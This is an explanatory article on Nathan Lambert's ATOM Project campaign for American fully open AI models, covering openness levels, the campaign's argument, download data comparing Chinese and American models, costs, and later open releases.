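# The ATOM Project: Nathan Lambert's campaign for American open models

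## What the ATOM Project is, who started it and who signed it

The ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, is a public campaign for the United States to build leading AI language models that anyone can download, study and modify. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, launched it on 4 August 2025 with an essay and a web page for collecting signatures. He complained that Chinese companies had taken over the supply of such models while the best American developers did not release theirs. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a later study of who uses which open models, found that Chinese models overtook American ones that summer.

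### Degrees of openness

A language model converts text into numbers and combines them with billions of other numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. During training, a program goes through huge amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Meta's first LLaMA models, from 2023, had 7 to 65 billion weights. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model, but everyone else has to go through its owner.

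Developers differ in how much of a model they release. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private and sells access through its own service, which makes Claude a closed model. R1 is an open-weight model because DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed it, put its weights online in January 2025. Users can run R1 on their own machines, without sending their data to DeepSeek, and can train it further for their own purposes. But DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so outsiders can't rebuild R1 or check what it learned from.

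The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, goes further with its Olmo models. It releases the weights, data and code. *Ai2 and fully Open AI models*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, also lists training recipes, evaluations and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Olmo is fully open, which is what the campaign means by "truly open". Scientists can use such a model to check whether it worked out an answer or the answer was already in its training text, and to see when in training an ability appeared.

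The boundaries are blurry in practice. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* describes degrees of openness and notes that few developers share data and code. In *Open Language Models* (2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their training data. Licences also differ. DeepSeek's permits nearly any use, including resale, while Meta's Llama 4 licence requires people who build on the model to put "Llama" in the new model's name. Much of the press coverage from 2025 uses "open source" for all of these releases, even when nobody outside the company has seen the training data.

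### From "American DeepSeek" to ATOM

In the summer of 2025 Lambert was a senior research scientist at Ai2, where he led work on post-training, the stage that teaches a text predictor to follow instructions and reason. He had helped build Ai2's first OLMo models. Before that he worked at Hugging Face, the company whose site hosts most open models, and at Google DeepMind and Facebook AI Research. He also wrote Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research. He ran the campaign in a personal capacity, according to the Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Initiative Seeks AI Lab to Build 'American Truly Open Models' (ATOM)*.

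Lambert published the first version on Interconnects on 4 July, as *The American DeepSeek Project*. He set a target of a fully open model at the scale of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 within two years, for roughly $100 million to $500 million, most of it for computing. He defined the target by scale because he expected the models people use to stop growing much, while better methods would get more out of the same size. So he was only aiming for fully open models in 2027 that could do what the best models of 2025 did. When he wrote, the best fully open models were only just catching up with the original GPT-4 of 2023.

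He admitted that the name was a stretch and that he had picked it so a broad public would recognise it. It was also a stretch because he was asking for more openness than DeepSeek had offered.

Several events had made the case urgent. As late as July 2024, by Lambert's account, Meta's Llama 3 outperformed every open Chinese model. DeepSeek then released V3 in December and R1 in January 2025. Alibaba followed with its Qwen3 family in April, MiniMax with M1 in June, and Moonshot AI and Zhipu with Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 in July. Fortune's *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) reported that even Baidu, once the leader in Chinese AI, had opened its ERNIE model to catch up with Alibaba and DeepSeek. Meta had disappointed some experts with Llama 4 in April, and Lambert's July post cites talk that the company was reconsidering openness altogether. He did not much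 blame Meta. He wrote in August that it was one American company racing at least five Chinese laboratories, and that people complained when it failed to win every time.

On 23 July the White House also endorsed open models in *America's AI Action Plan*, which has a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". The text, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, includes the sentence "We need to ensure America has leading open models founded on American values." The White House said such models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research, and left each developer to decide what to release. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the support unexpected, given worries inside the administration that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge.

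The measures were modest. They included a better market for renting computing power, a new federal research strategy, help for small businesses that want to adopt open models, and more support for the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives academics access to computing, data and models. None of them funds the training of a large open model. Lambert, who had co-written Ai2's official comment on the Plan, welcomed the section the same day in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, but he noted the lack of such funding. He argued that if the government spreads a big pool of chips across all of academia, no single place has enough to train a competitive model. *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, a letter published in a newsletter the following week, called the Plan a very positive step but not enough by itself to keep the American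 lead.

Twelve days after the Plan, Lambert relaunched his project under a name he hoped would last longer. In July he had given two aims: to bring AI research back onto American or Western tools, and to reduce the risk that a few closed, for-profit models become the only basis for advanced products. In August he still worried about corporate power, but he wrote far more about competition with China and called the work of the closed American laboratories "extraordinary". He had also become more impatient. His timeline had gone from two years in early July to about 18 months by the day of the Plan, and in August he asked for action that could deliver frontier open models within 6 to 12 months.

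### The argument, and its weak point

The founding text, Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, makes a case that runs in four steps.

1. Open models are the raw material of AI research. Few scientists outside the large companies can train a big model from nothing, so they start from one they can download. Lambert's example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code. He considered it the most exciting research area of the moment, and researchers were doing most of that work on Alibaba's Qwen.
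2. Open research produces the next breakthroughs. Google invented the Transformer, the design underlying ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and shared it with everyone.
3. Whoever supplies the models gains influence. Researchers and businesses build their habits and tools around what they use, and the supplier collects the attention and a quiet form of soft power.
4. So the United States has to supply the models itself, which in Lambert's estimate takes at least one laboratory with 10,000 or more leading-edge chips.

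Lambert also worries about hidden backdoors and censored answers in Chinese models, and he compares the free models to the subsidised exports that undercut American manufacturers. His argument depends less on these concerns. In July he had called it very unlikely that Chinese models would plant vulnerabilities in the near future, though he thought nobody could ever prove that they cannot.

The claim about breakthroughs is the weak one. Lambert says Google and the rest of the industry stopped sharing their science in about 2022, yet three years later he opened his July post by granting that America had the best models, in Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had also released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing how it trained it, so at least one large advance of the period came from unpublished research. America was still ahead in 2026, when Brookings' *Why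 Washington fears China's open-source AI* put Chinese models at 90% of the capabilities of an American one, though that figure is rough.

The Transformer is also an awkward example because it supports publishing papers but is little evidence about releasing weights. Researchers at a rich company invented it and published a paper, and nobody had to download another company's large model to come up with the idea.

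Lambert anticipated part of this objection. He replied that closed laboratories "can only cover so many of the potential ideas" because they spend most of their resources on the next model, whereas the open community works on ideas that may take two, five or ten years to prove useful. If he is right, three good years for the closed laboratories prove little, since they may be using ideas that others published earlier. But readers can't check this from the essay, because Lambert doesn't count the recent ideas that began outside the large companies and ended up in a leading product. His claim about ideas that take ten years to prove useful is also hard to refute any sooner.

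Research that uses a country's models also doesn't benefit only that country. If a student in California discovers something using Qwen and publishes it, OpenAI can read the paper as easily as Alibaba can. Alibaba does gain standing, and perhaps a body of research that suits its own models.

A more modest version of the argument holds up better. The White House argued in the Plan that academics often need a model's weights and training data to run rigorous experiments. That is true however well the closed laboratories do. American scientists who depend on foreign models with undisclosed training data can't run some of those experiments, even if the United States still leads in AI.

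### The signatories

When Lambert introduced the essay, he called the project "a community movement, rather than me fundraising, starting an organization." The campaign consisted of the essay, a form for signatures and conversations with people who had money or influence. In an interview with The New Stack, quoted in *Nathan Lambert's ATOM Project Seeks American Open Source AI Models* (Price, 2025), Lambert said that he had never sought broad public support, that his strategy was to "target key people" in the field, and that he had also spoken to policymakers in Washington.

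A late 2025 version of the campaign's website, The ATOM Project, lists fifteen notable signatories. The right-hand column below uses a list of American model builders that the campaign added to the site on 23 November 2025.

| Position | Signatories | Open models from their organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | Christopher Manning and Percy Liang (Stanford), Sergey Levine (UC Berkeley) | Marin (Stanford) |
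| Heads of organisations | Clement Delangue (Hugging Face), Ali Farhadi (Ai2), Vincent Weisser (Prime Intellect), Ross Taylor (General Reasoning), Dylan Patel (SemiAnalysis) | SmolLM (Hugging Face), Olmo (Ai2), Trinity (Prime Intellect, with Arcee and Datology) |
| Chipmaker | Oleksii Kuchaiev, director of applied research at Nvidia | Nemotron |
| Investor | Bill Gurley (Benchmark) | None listed |
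| Policy | Miles Brundage, former head of policy research at OpenAI | None listed |
| Software and teaching | Soumith Chintala (PyTorch), Jeremy Howard (fast.ai), Sebastian Raschka (author), Andrew Trask (OpenMined) | None listed |

Six of the fifteen work for organisations that build open models. Three of those six, Farhadi, Weisser and Delangue, run organisations that could plausibly receive the money the campaign wants spent. Nvidia would also sell the chips. Lambert is in a similar position. The August essay names no recipient, but in July he had written "I want to do this at Ai2", where Farhadi was chief executive. These interests make the list weak evidence of disinterested agreement, though they don't make the argument wrong, and people who train open models know better than most what it costs. Support from people listed without an open-model project, such as Brundage, who had commented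 on a draft of the July post, is stronger evidence.

The Washington Post listed Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, among the supporters at the launch, as did *Can America Catch Up?*, Rudra's article on the site It's FOSS. Lambert mentioned "OpenAI C-suite executives" as a surprise among the signers. Kwon is not among the fifteen supporters shown on the later version of the ATOM Project's site. That list is only a selection, so his absence does not establish that he withdrew, but it would be a mistake to cite him as a current backer. Corporate support for open weights grew much broader later, when Amazon and AMD joined the July 2026 industry letter that Microsoft published.

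### Reception in the press

Early coverage was friendly. The Post presented the campaign as a response to a real gap, since the United States had produced no major open release after Llama 4. That changed the day after the launch, when OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss. Lambert told the paper that much of the difficulty was "a coordination problem". He said earlier open efforts such as Bloom and Pythia had accepted more legal risk for the sake of science and had suffered from a lack of money.

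Both the Post and Rudra described the aim as creating an American laboratory. That fairly reflects the essay's recommendation, though it can suggest that Lambert was setting one up. Neither Rudra nor the long passage from the Post quoted on Slashdot included an opponent's view.

The objections came from Slashdot readers, one of whom asked why anybody should restrict the comparison to open models when people who want the best AI do not care whether it is open. Another reader answered that a company can withdraw a closed model or change its price and terms at any time, and that OpenAI had just taken GPT-4o away from users. A third objected to the cost. Lambert had estimated that access to 10,000 advanced chips would cost at least $100 million. This reader concluded that only the government could pay that much, with taxpayers' money, and that AI companies should spend their shareholders' money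 instead. Lambert had addressed his appeal to private companies and philanthropies as well as federal agencies, without saying how much he expected from each.

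## The evidence that Chinese open models overtook American ones

Lambert supported the August 2025 essay with data on how often people download and adapt each country's models and on how the models rank for quality. The download and adaptation data came from Hugging Face and covered six developers (Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek). By his count on Interconnects, the leading American models and the leading Chinese models had each reached about 300 million downloads at the launch, but the Chinese total was growing faster and was about to pass the American one.

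The American lead had been large. Llama 2, released in 2023, had about 60 million downloads, compared with 10 million for a Qwen family with twice as many models. A generation later, Llama 3 led Qwen 2.5 by only 20 million downloads, and both had passed 120 million.

China was already well ahead in new derivatives, which are models made by training an existing one further. More than 40% of the language models appearing on Hugging Face each month were built on Qwen, while Llama's share had fallen from nearly 50% in autumn 2024 to 15%. American models still had more derivatives in total. On quality, Chinese organisations had built the top ten open models on LMArena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, and the top three on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

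### How the ATOM Report counts

In April 2026, Lambert and Florian Brand published a report with a much fuller count, tracking about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. They leave out image generators and the small models that only sort or index text, because those can be downloaded in huge numbers with little effect on how the technology develops.

Hugging Face supplied download figures for the six developers from November 2023 to 10 July 2025. Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from these figures, using a threshold of 2.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the daily counts). Since early July 2025, their own program has recorded every public model's running download total each day. They add this later growth to the older totals without filtering it.

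China passed the United States in late July 2025, within weeks of the change in method. Unfiltered spikes can only raise the later totals, so part of the sixfold growth that Lambert and Brand report for the year to March 2026 may come from that change. The comparison between countries is more reliable, because the method changed on the same day for both. It would still be skewed if spikes inflated the totals for Qwen's many small models more than those for American models.

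Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by a tag in which the uploader names the parent model. They count a derivative only if the parent is on their list and the new model has more than five downloads, and they ignore copies that merely convert a model to run on a personal computer. Their third measure is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that each month's ten most used open models processed. These figures came from OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to many companies' models.

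They assign each model to a country by its developer's headquarters, which they call an imperfect proxy. Under this rule, a model DeepSeek made by further training Meta's Llama counts as Chinese. They count Hugging Face's SmolLM as European, although the campaign's website lists it among American models. Neither case changes the totals much.

### China's lead, and Qwen's part in it

In March 2025 American models had 177 million cumulative downloads and Chinese ones 97 million. A year later China had 1.15 billion, the United States 723 million and Europe 163 million. China's share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. On OpenRouter its share of tokens went from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. (Lambert and Brand also put the total for all their tracked models at "over 3 billion", although their regional figures add up to 2.04 billion. The filtering may explain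 the difference, but they don't say so.)

Alibaba's Qwen models account for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads. The other Chinese developers have about 208 million combined, far below the American total. Qwen's share of Chinese derivatives is even larger. In February 2026, Qwen accounted for 69% of all derivatives and China as a whole for 70%.

Qwen passed Llama in cumulative downloads in September 2025, by 325.4 million to 323.7 million. Lambert and Brand date Qwen's first lead in new derivatives to June 2024, but they attribute that month's spike mostly to spam, and Meta led for the rest of the year. They see the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024 as the turning point. Llama declined slowly, and Lambert noted in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* in January 2026 that it was still by far the most downloaded Western family, although Meta no longer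 updated it.

The Chinese lead in quality is smaller. Lambert and Brand compare each region's best open model using Arena (formerly LMArena), which calculates ratings from people's votes between two anonymous answers, and Artificial Analysis, which combines scores from standard tests. China moved ahead late in 2024. DeepSeek V3 passed the best American open model on Arena that December, and China still led in January 2026.

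Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in quality can become a large lead in adoption because people default to the best model available, but that can't be the whole explanation. In January 2026, Lambert ranked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b slightly behind MiniMax's M2 on the Artificial Analysis index. Yet gpt-oss-120b had 10.3 million downloads in its first 90 days, compared with 372,000 for MiniMax's next version, M2.1. A famous developer, a convenient size or a simple licence can evidently matter more than a few points on an index.

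### Comparing models of the same size and age

Raw totals favour old models, which have had longer to collect downloads, and small ones, which are cheap to run. Lambert and Brand therefore introduced the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D(m, t) is the number of times model m has been downloaded t days after its release. The cutoff, C₁₀(b, t), is the tenth-highest count at the same age among the most popular models in size class b. A score above 1 means the model is ahead of the pace needed for a top-ten place in its class. Lambert and Brand use the tenth-ranked model because one very popular model can raise the average for small models to about ten times the median.

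DeepSeek OCR, a model with 3 billion weights that reads text in images, had 302,000 downloads after seven days. The cutoff for its class at that age was about 24,000, and 302,000 divided by 24,000 is about 12.6. (Lambert and Brand print 12.68 because they divide by the unrounded cutoff.)

The American model gpt-oss-120b has the most striking score, a RAM of 20.31 after 180 days, when it had 21.5 million downloads. The score is high partly because few models with between 100 and 250 billion weights have ever been popular. RAM also doesn't adjust for the growth of Hugging Face, which gives recent models a larger audience at launch than models from 2024 had. But gpt-oss-120b also outscored its contemporaries. After 60 days it scored 13.68, compared with 10.96 for Nvidia's Nemotron Super, 6.71 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B and 0.68 for MiniMax M2.1.

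That is good evidence that developers will adopt a large American model when a competitive one exists, which supports the campaign's case for building more. It is weaker evidence that a new laboratory would do as well, since OpenAI and Nvidia are two of the best-known names in AI. We also can't infer much from it about demand for full openness. OpenAI kept the training data for gpt-oss private, and its open models had 79 million downloads between July 2025 and March 2026, compared with 14.8 million for Ai2's fully open models over almost the same period.

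Lambert and Brand wrongly date the release of gpt-oss to September 2025. OpenAI released it on 5 August, the day Lambert wrote about it on Interconnects. Even if the RAM calculation had used the wrong date, the 180-day score would change by less than a fifth.

### Do downloads measure use?

Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download, including automated requests. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a popular tool for running models, whose automated tests download OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses. Automated requests mostly inflate the counts of small models. Downloads can also understate use, because a company can download a model once, store it and serve any number of customers from that copy. Lambert calls downloads "a very noisy metric", though the best one available.

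Large models have odd counts too. DeepSeek V3.2 had only 648,000 downloads 90 days after its release, and Lambert and Brand describe it as underperforming. But their list from 23 May 2026 shows 16 million downloads, when the model was less than 180 days old. They don't explain how the count grew 25-fold in under three months. Businesses may have adopted the model late, or someone's software may have started downloading it repeatedly.

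A bigger problem for the campaign is that models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about 75% of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models together had about 33 million downloads, as many as OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Lambert's essay also asks for small models, but the expensive part of his proposal is a frontier model of 200 to 600 billion weights or more. The headline figure of 1.15 billion downloads is very weak evidence about models that large.

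The most downloaded models in each size class are more informative. The table uses Lambert and Brand's list from 23 May 2026 and gives sizes in billions of weights and downloads in millions.

| Size | Leading Chinese model | Leading American model | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Qwen3-0.6B (108) | Gemma 3 1B (36.5) | China |
| 1–5 | Qwen3-VL-2B (206.8) | Llama 3.2 1B (68.6) | China |
| 7–9 | Qwen2.5-7B (133.8) | Llama 3.1 8B (152.4) | US |
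| 10–50 | Qwen2.5-14B (37.6) | gpt-oss-20b (68.3) | US |
| 50–100 | Qwen3-Next-80B (15.3) | Llama 3.1 70B (21.6) | US |
| 100–250 | Qwen3-235B (4.4) | gpt-oss-120b (37.8) | US |
| Over 250 | DeepSeek-R1 (24.8) | Llama 3.1 405B (20.6) | China |

American models hold first place in four of the seven classes, which the national totals don't show. But three of those four models are old Llamas or come from a class with little competition, and a table that lists only the top model in each class doesn't show how many popular models China has.

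Eight of the ten most downloaded models above 250 billion parameters are Chinese. Together they have nearly four times the downloads of the two American ones, which are both versions of Llama 3.1 405B from 2024. DeepSeek's models account for 47% of the tracked downloads in this size class. American companies also build on large Chinese models. Lambert's example is the coding tool Cursor, whose Composer model started from one. This evidence about large models supports the campaign much better than Qwen's hundreds of millions of downloads do, even though the numbers are far smaller.

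OpenRouter's figures are closer to real use because they count the text that models processed, but they cover only the monthly top ten. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, but zero only means that Llama had dropped out of the top ten. Shares also swing sharply. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27.2% by January.

OpenRouter's customers may not be typical either. According to a16z's *State of AI*, a study of the service's traffic, OpenRouter was processing over a trillion tokens a day in late 2025, while OpenAI's developer service alone averaged about 8.6 trillion. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter but decided against it because of its limited range of models and users, and its bias towards models that developers can't get through another service.

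Lambert and Brand reply that all their data sources correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trend. This is a reasonable defence of the national result, since automated tests on Hugging Face and paying customers on OpenRouter are unlikely to have both moved towards China in the same year for unrelated reasons. But downloads and derivatives come from the same site, so they are not fully independent checks, and Lambert and Brand publish no correlation figures. The sources also agree less about which Chinese models lead. Qwen dominates downloads, but DeepSeek and Xiaomi led on OpenRouter in January 2026, and Xiaomi did so without a matching rise in downloads.

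### What other researchers counted

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records up to August 2025, covering 851,000 models of every kind, including image and speech models. They counted at most one download per user per day. They also ignored downloads made more than a year after a model's creation, to exclude old models that software keeps fetching. Among models from the final year, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%.

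The study also puts the two countries close together in the summer of 2025, with China slightly ahead, which supports Lambert's timing. Its method is independent of his, but four of its nine authors work at Hugging Face, whose chief executive signed Lambert's petition. The study ends just as China's lead began to widen, so it can't confirm the 428 million gap that Lambert and Brand found by March 2026.

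More than half of the downloads in that final year were of models published by individuals and online groups not tied to a country. Many of these publishers repackage other people's models. One group, which prepares models for the desktop program LM Studio, had 16.4% of all downloads, almost as much as China. The national shares therefore depend heavily on who gets credit for a repackaged model. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, an article on the same study, gives China 44.2% and the United States 27.9%. Its figures probably come from the study's live dashboard, which uses rougher public data, and they attribute a much smaller share to publishers without a country. China leads by about one percentage point in the study and about sixteen in the article.

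Longpre and colleagues also found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. This decline is relevant to the "truly open" part of the campaign's name, but Lambert and Brand can't measure it because they treat all open-weight models alike.

In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) put China's share of the past year's downloads at 41%, the largest of any country, and counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen. It also noted that total downloads exaggerate the dominance of small models, partly because there are so many of them. By RAM's data, the median top-ten model with 1 to 9 billion weights gets only about four times the downloads of its counterpart above 100 billion.

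The gap kept growing. Interconnects now tracks downloads on a public dashboard updated daily, and Hugging Face published new figures in August 2026. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a notice from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, reports those figures as about 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen so far that year, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. The Qwen figure is more than double Lambert and Brand's all-time count from March, probably in part because it covers more kinds of model. According to Constellation Research, the August report counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones a day.

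Alibaba's own numbers are higher, but it is unclear what period its count of 3 billion downloads covers. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports it as the total for the past six months, while CCPIT describes it as a cumulative count across all platforms. Alibaba also says that Qwen has more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure.

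These totals don't show who is downloading the models, and Lambert worries specifically that American researchers and companies depend on Chinese models. Hugging Face found that developers tend to use models from their own region, so some of Qwen's lead may reflect China's large number of developers. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looked at users in the United States and China through software projects, scientific papers and patents. It found that developers in the two countries adopted the major open models at similar rates just after release, but adoption then levelled off sooner in the United States.

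Evidence about scientists supports the worry more strongly. Jin and colleagues found that American researchers engage with Chinese open models about as much as Chinese researchers do. Researchers at American companies refer to them too, though they have a modest preference for American models. American patents almost never mention Qwen or DeepSeek, while they often name Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use the Chinese models but avoid admitting it in legal documents. Publication delay may also be a reason, since the United States normally publishes patent applications 18 months after filing. Most of those available by mid-2026 therefore date from 2024 or earlier, before China took the lead.

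## The proposal: large open labs, full openness, and what has been built since

Lambert proposes a new kind of American lab to remedy this dependence. In the ATOM essay on Interconnects, he asks for "at least one lab" that trains open models on 10,000 or more AI training chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. The team would have fifty to a few hundred people. The largest models should have 200 to 600 billion weights or more and use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides a model's weights into groups and activates only a few groups for each word. He also wants a family of smaller models, some of which could run on an iPhone. He wants the first frontier models within 6 to 12 months.

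He is less clear about the number of laboratories. Later in the same essay, he calls for "multiple clusters" of this size and several centres, so that researchers can learn from each other and one failure doesn't end the effort. The campaign's website later called explicitly for "multiple labs". The number matters because each extra laboratory adds the full price of a cluster.

### Why 10,000 chips, and why in one place

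DeepSeek's technical report on V3 offers a way to check the figure. V3 has 671 billion weights, and its final training run took about 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. A cluster of 10,000 of these chips would finish that run in 279 hours, or about 12 days, if it worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's smaller cluster. It could complete the run 31 times in a year.

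DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in about two months. The rest of Lambert's proposed 10,000-chip cluster is for testing mixtures of training data, trying out designs on small models, and recovering from failed runs. He calls 10,000 chips an entry point for experimenting quickly while a large run is under way. He also considers V3's famous $5 million price misleading because it leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek's researchers themselves wrote.

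The chips have to be together because they constantly exchange results during training, which requires a very fast network. If the government divided 10,000 chips equally among 100 universities, each would have 100, and the V3 run would take one of them more than three years. Lambert therefore supports the National AI Research Resource as a way to broaden access but doesn't expect it to produce a leading model. But a hundred chips are plenty for studying or adapting a model that someone else has trained, so a shared scheme and a large laboratory would serve different purposes.

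### What it costs and who might pay

DeepSeek's researchers assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. At that price, renting 10,000 chips costs $175 million a year, not including salaries and data. Lambert's minimum of $100 million would cover about seven months of rental, which is enough for a first model within his deadline but not for a lasting institution.

Lambert appeals to companies, philanthropies and federal agencies but doesn't propose a budget. He also doesn't say who would own the chips, who would decide what to release, or what should happen if the first model disappoints. He calls publishing the data, code and checkpoints "the best outcome", so it is unclear whether a sponsor who kept the data private would have met his request.

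By 2026, Lambert believed that only a consortium of companies could pay for open models near the frontier in the long run, as he argued in an Interconnects post copied on the site Personal Learnings. He saw Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition as an attempt to start such a consortium with a single rich company's money.

The largest public contribution came on 14 August 2025, when the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia announced $152 million for an Ai2-led project to build open models for science, with $75 million from the NSF and $77 million from Nvidia. Ai2 promised "leading open multimodal models", which handle images as well as text. The funding averages about $30 million a year over the project's five years, roughly a sixth of the rent for Lambert's cluster. The announcement came ten days after his essay, too soon for the campaign to have caused it, because federal grants of this size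 take many months to review.

Private investors provided much more. Reflection AI, an American start-up, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open frontier models. That sum would cover eleven years' rent on Lambert's proposed cluster.

### What researchers can do with a fully open model

Ai2's two main projects open up different parts of model development. Tülu 3, released in November 2024, is a post-training recipe published with its data and code. Ai2 applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1, whose original training data is private. Researchers can repeat and change the post-training, but they can't check what Llama had learned beforehand.

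Olmo 3, released in November 2025, covers the whole process and has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 also updated OlmoTrace, which GeekWire says lets researchers trace a model's reasoning steps back to the training data that influenced them.

A 2025 experiment shows why this matters. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues further trained a Qwen model specialised in mathematics by rewarding its answers at random. Its score on 500 competition problems rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and older Olmo models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

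Shao and colleagues suspected that the training brought out a useful habit Qwen already had, working through problems in computer code. Other researchers suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Outsiders can't settle this by searching Qwen's training data, because Alibaba hasn't published it. Ai2 repeated the random-reward test on Olmo 3 and found no improvement. Anyone who doubts that result can search Olmo 3's training text for the test problems.

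This is stronger support for full openness than anything in the ATOM essay. It also casts doubt on Lambert's example of open research, since some of the findings about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may have reflected Qwen's hidden training data.

In the Olmo 3 paper, Ai2 compared its 32-billion-weight reasoning model with Alibaba's Qwen3 of the same size. Olmo scored 96% on a set of competition mathematics problems and Qwen 95%, but on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, Olmo scored 58% and Qwen 67%. Ai2 trained on about 6 trillion tokens, a sixth of what Alibaba used, so this is a good result for the money. Ai2 put the model's cost at $2.75 million, based on about 1,000 H100s running for eight weeks at $2 per chip-hour.

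But 32 billion weights is less than a sixth of the minimum Lambert set for a frontier model. Ai2's budget explains most of that shortfall, and a richer laboratory could publish everything about a larger model. However, a developer who publishes the training text can't include material licensed on condition of secrecy, makes it easier for copyright holders to sue, and gives competitors the recipe for free.

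### The American models that followed

American developers have released many open models since August 2025, several of them much larger than Olmo. Sizes in the table are in billions of weights, with brackets showing how many are active for each word. Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that allows nearly any use, including commercial.

| Model | Released | Size | What the developer released |
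|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 (5) | Weights, under Apache 2.0 |
| Stanford Marin 32B | October 2025 | 32 (all) | Weights, data, code and training logs, under Apache 2.0 |
| Ai2 Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | 32 (all) | Weights, data, code and checkpoints, under Apache 2.0 |
| Arcee Trinity Large | January 2026 | 400 (13) | Weights, including a raw checkpoint, under Apache 2.0 |
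| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | 120 (12) | Weights and much of the data, under Nvidia's own licence |
| Meta Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816 (42) | Weights, plus software for running and retraining it |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 1,100 (55) | Weights, under Amazon's own licence |

Reflection introduced its first large open model, Beam, on 5 October 2026. Thinking Machines, another American start-up, followed with Inkling 2 Small on 5 November.

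Only Marin and Olmo are fully open, and they are the smallest models in the table. Nvidia comes closest to combining scale with openness. As VentureBeat reported, Arcee, a small company in San Francisco, took the unusual step of releasing a copy of Trinity Large saved after 10 trillion tokens, before any post-training. Researchers can use it to see what a large model learns from text alone.

Trinity is also the best test of Lambert's estimate. Arcee trained it in 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300s, which are perhaps two and a half times as fast as H100s, and said the whole effort took six months and $20 million. Trinity met his deadline and minimum size with about half the computing power he called for and a fifth of the money. It didn't meet his standard of quality, since he wanted frontier open models to be "the best models in the world". That may require a large cluster, but a lab can begin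 with less, as Arcee did.

The largest models have also kept growing, contrary to what Lambert expected in July 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion weights, more than four times as many as V3. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected the model to become the best open-weight model in the world.

The computation needed for training has risen less than these sizes suggest, because it depends mainly on the number of active weights and the amount of text. Ergo has 55 billion active weights and V3 has 37 billion, so training Ergo on the same amount of text would take about 1.5 times as much computation, or less than three weeks on Lambert's cluster. Running such models is the more immediate problem. Even the smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight of Nvidia's latest data-centre chips,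 according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). Few university groups have those to spare, which is a good reason to build the family of smaller models as well.

### Licences that ask for a share

Ergo's licence allows companies to use the model in their own products, change it and sell the result. But a company that hosts Ergo for other people needs a separate contract with Amazon if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in total annual revenue. As KIberblick points out, a large group that sells access to Ergo as a sideline quickly passes that threshold. The licence also forbids users to reconstruct the training data, whereas Ai2 publishes Olmo's.

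Florian Brand, Lambert's co-author on the ATOM Report, said this kind of revenue-sharing licence was increasingly common when the two discussed Ergo in December. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, replied that it was crucial to find out whether such licences earn developers anything, because that may decide whether American open models last. If the licences do earn money, the campaign may get a steady supply of large models, but on worse terms than the Chinese models it complained about. One of the campaign's original points was that Qwen had a simpler licence than Llama.

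### How the new models compare with the Chinese ones

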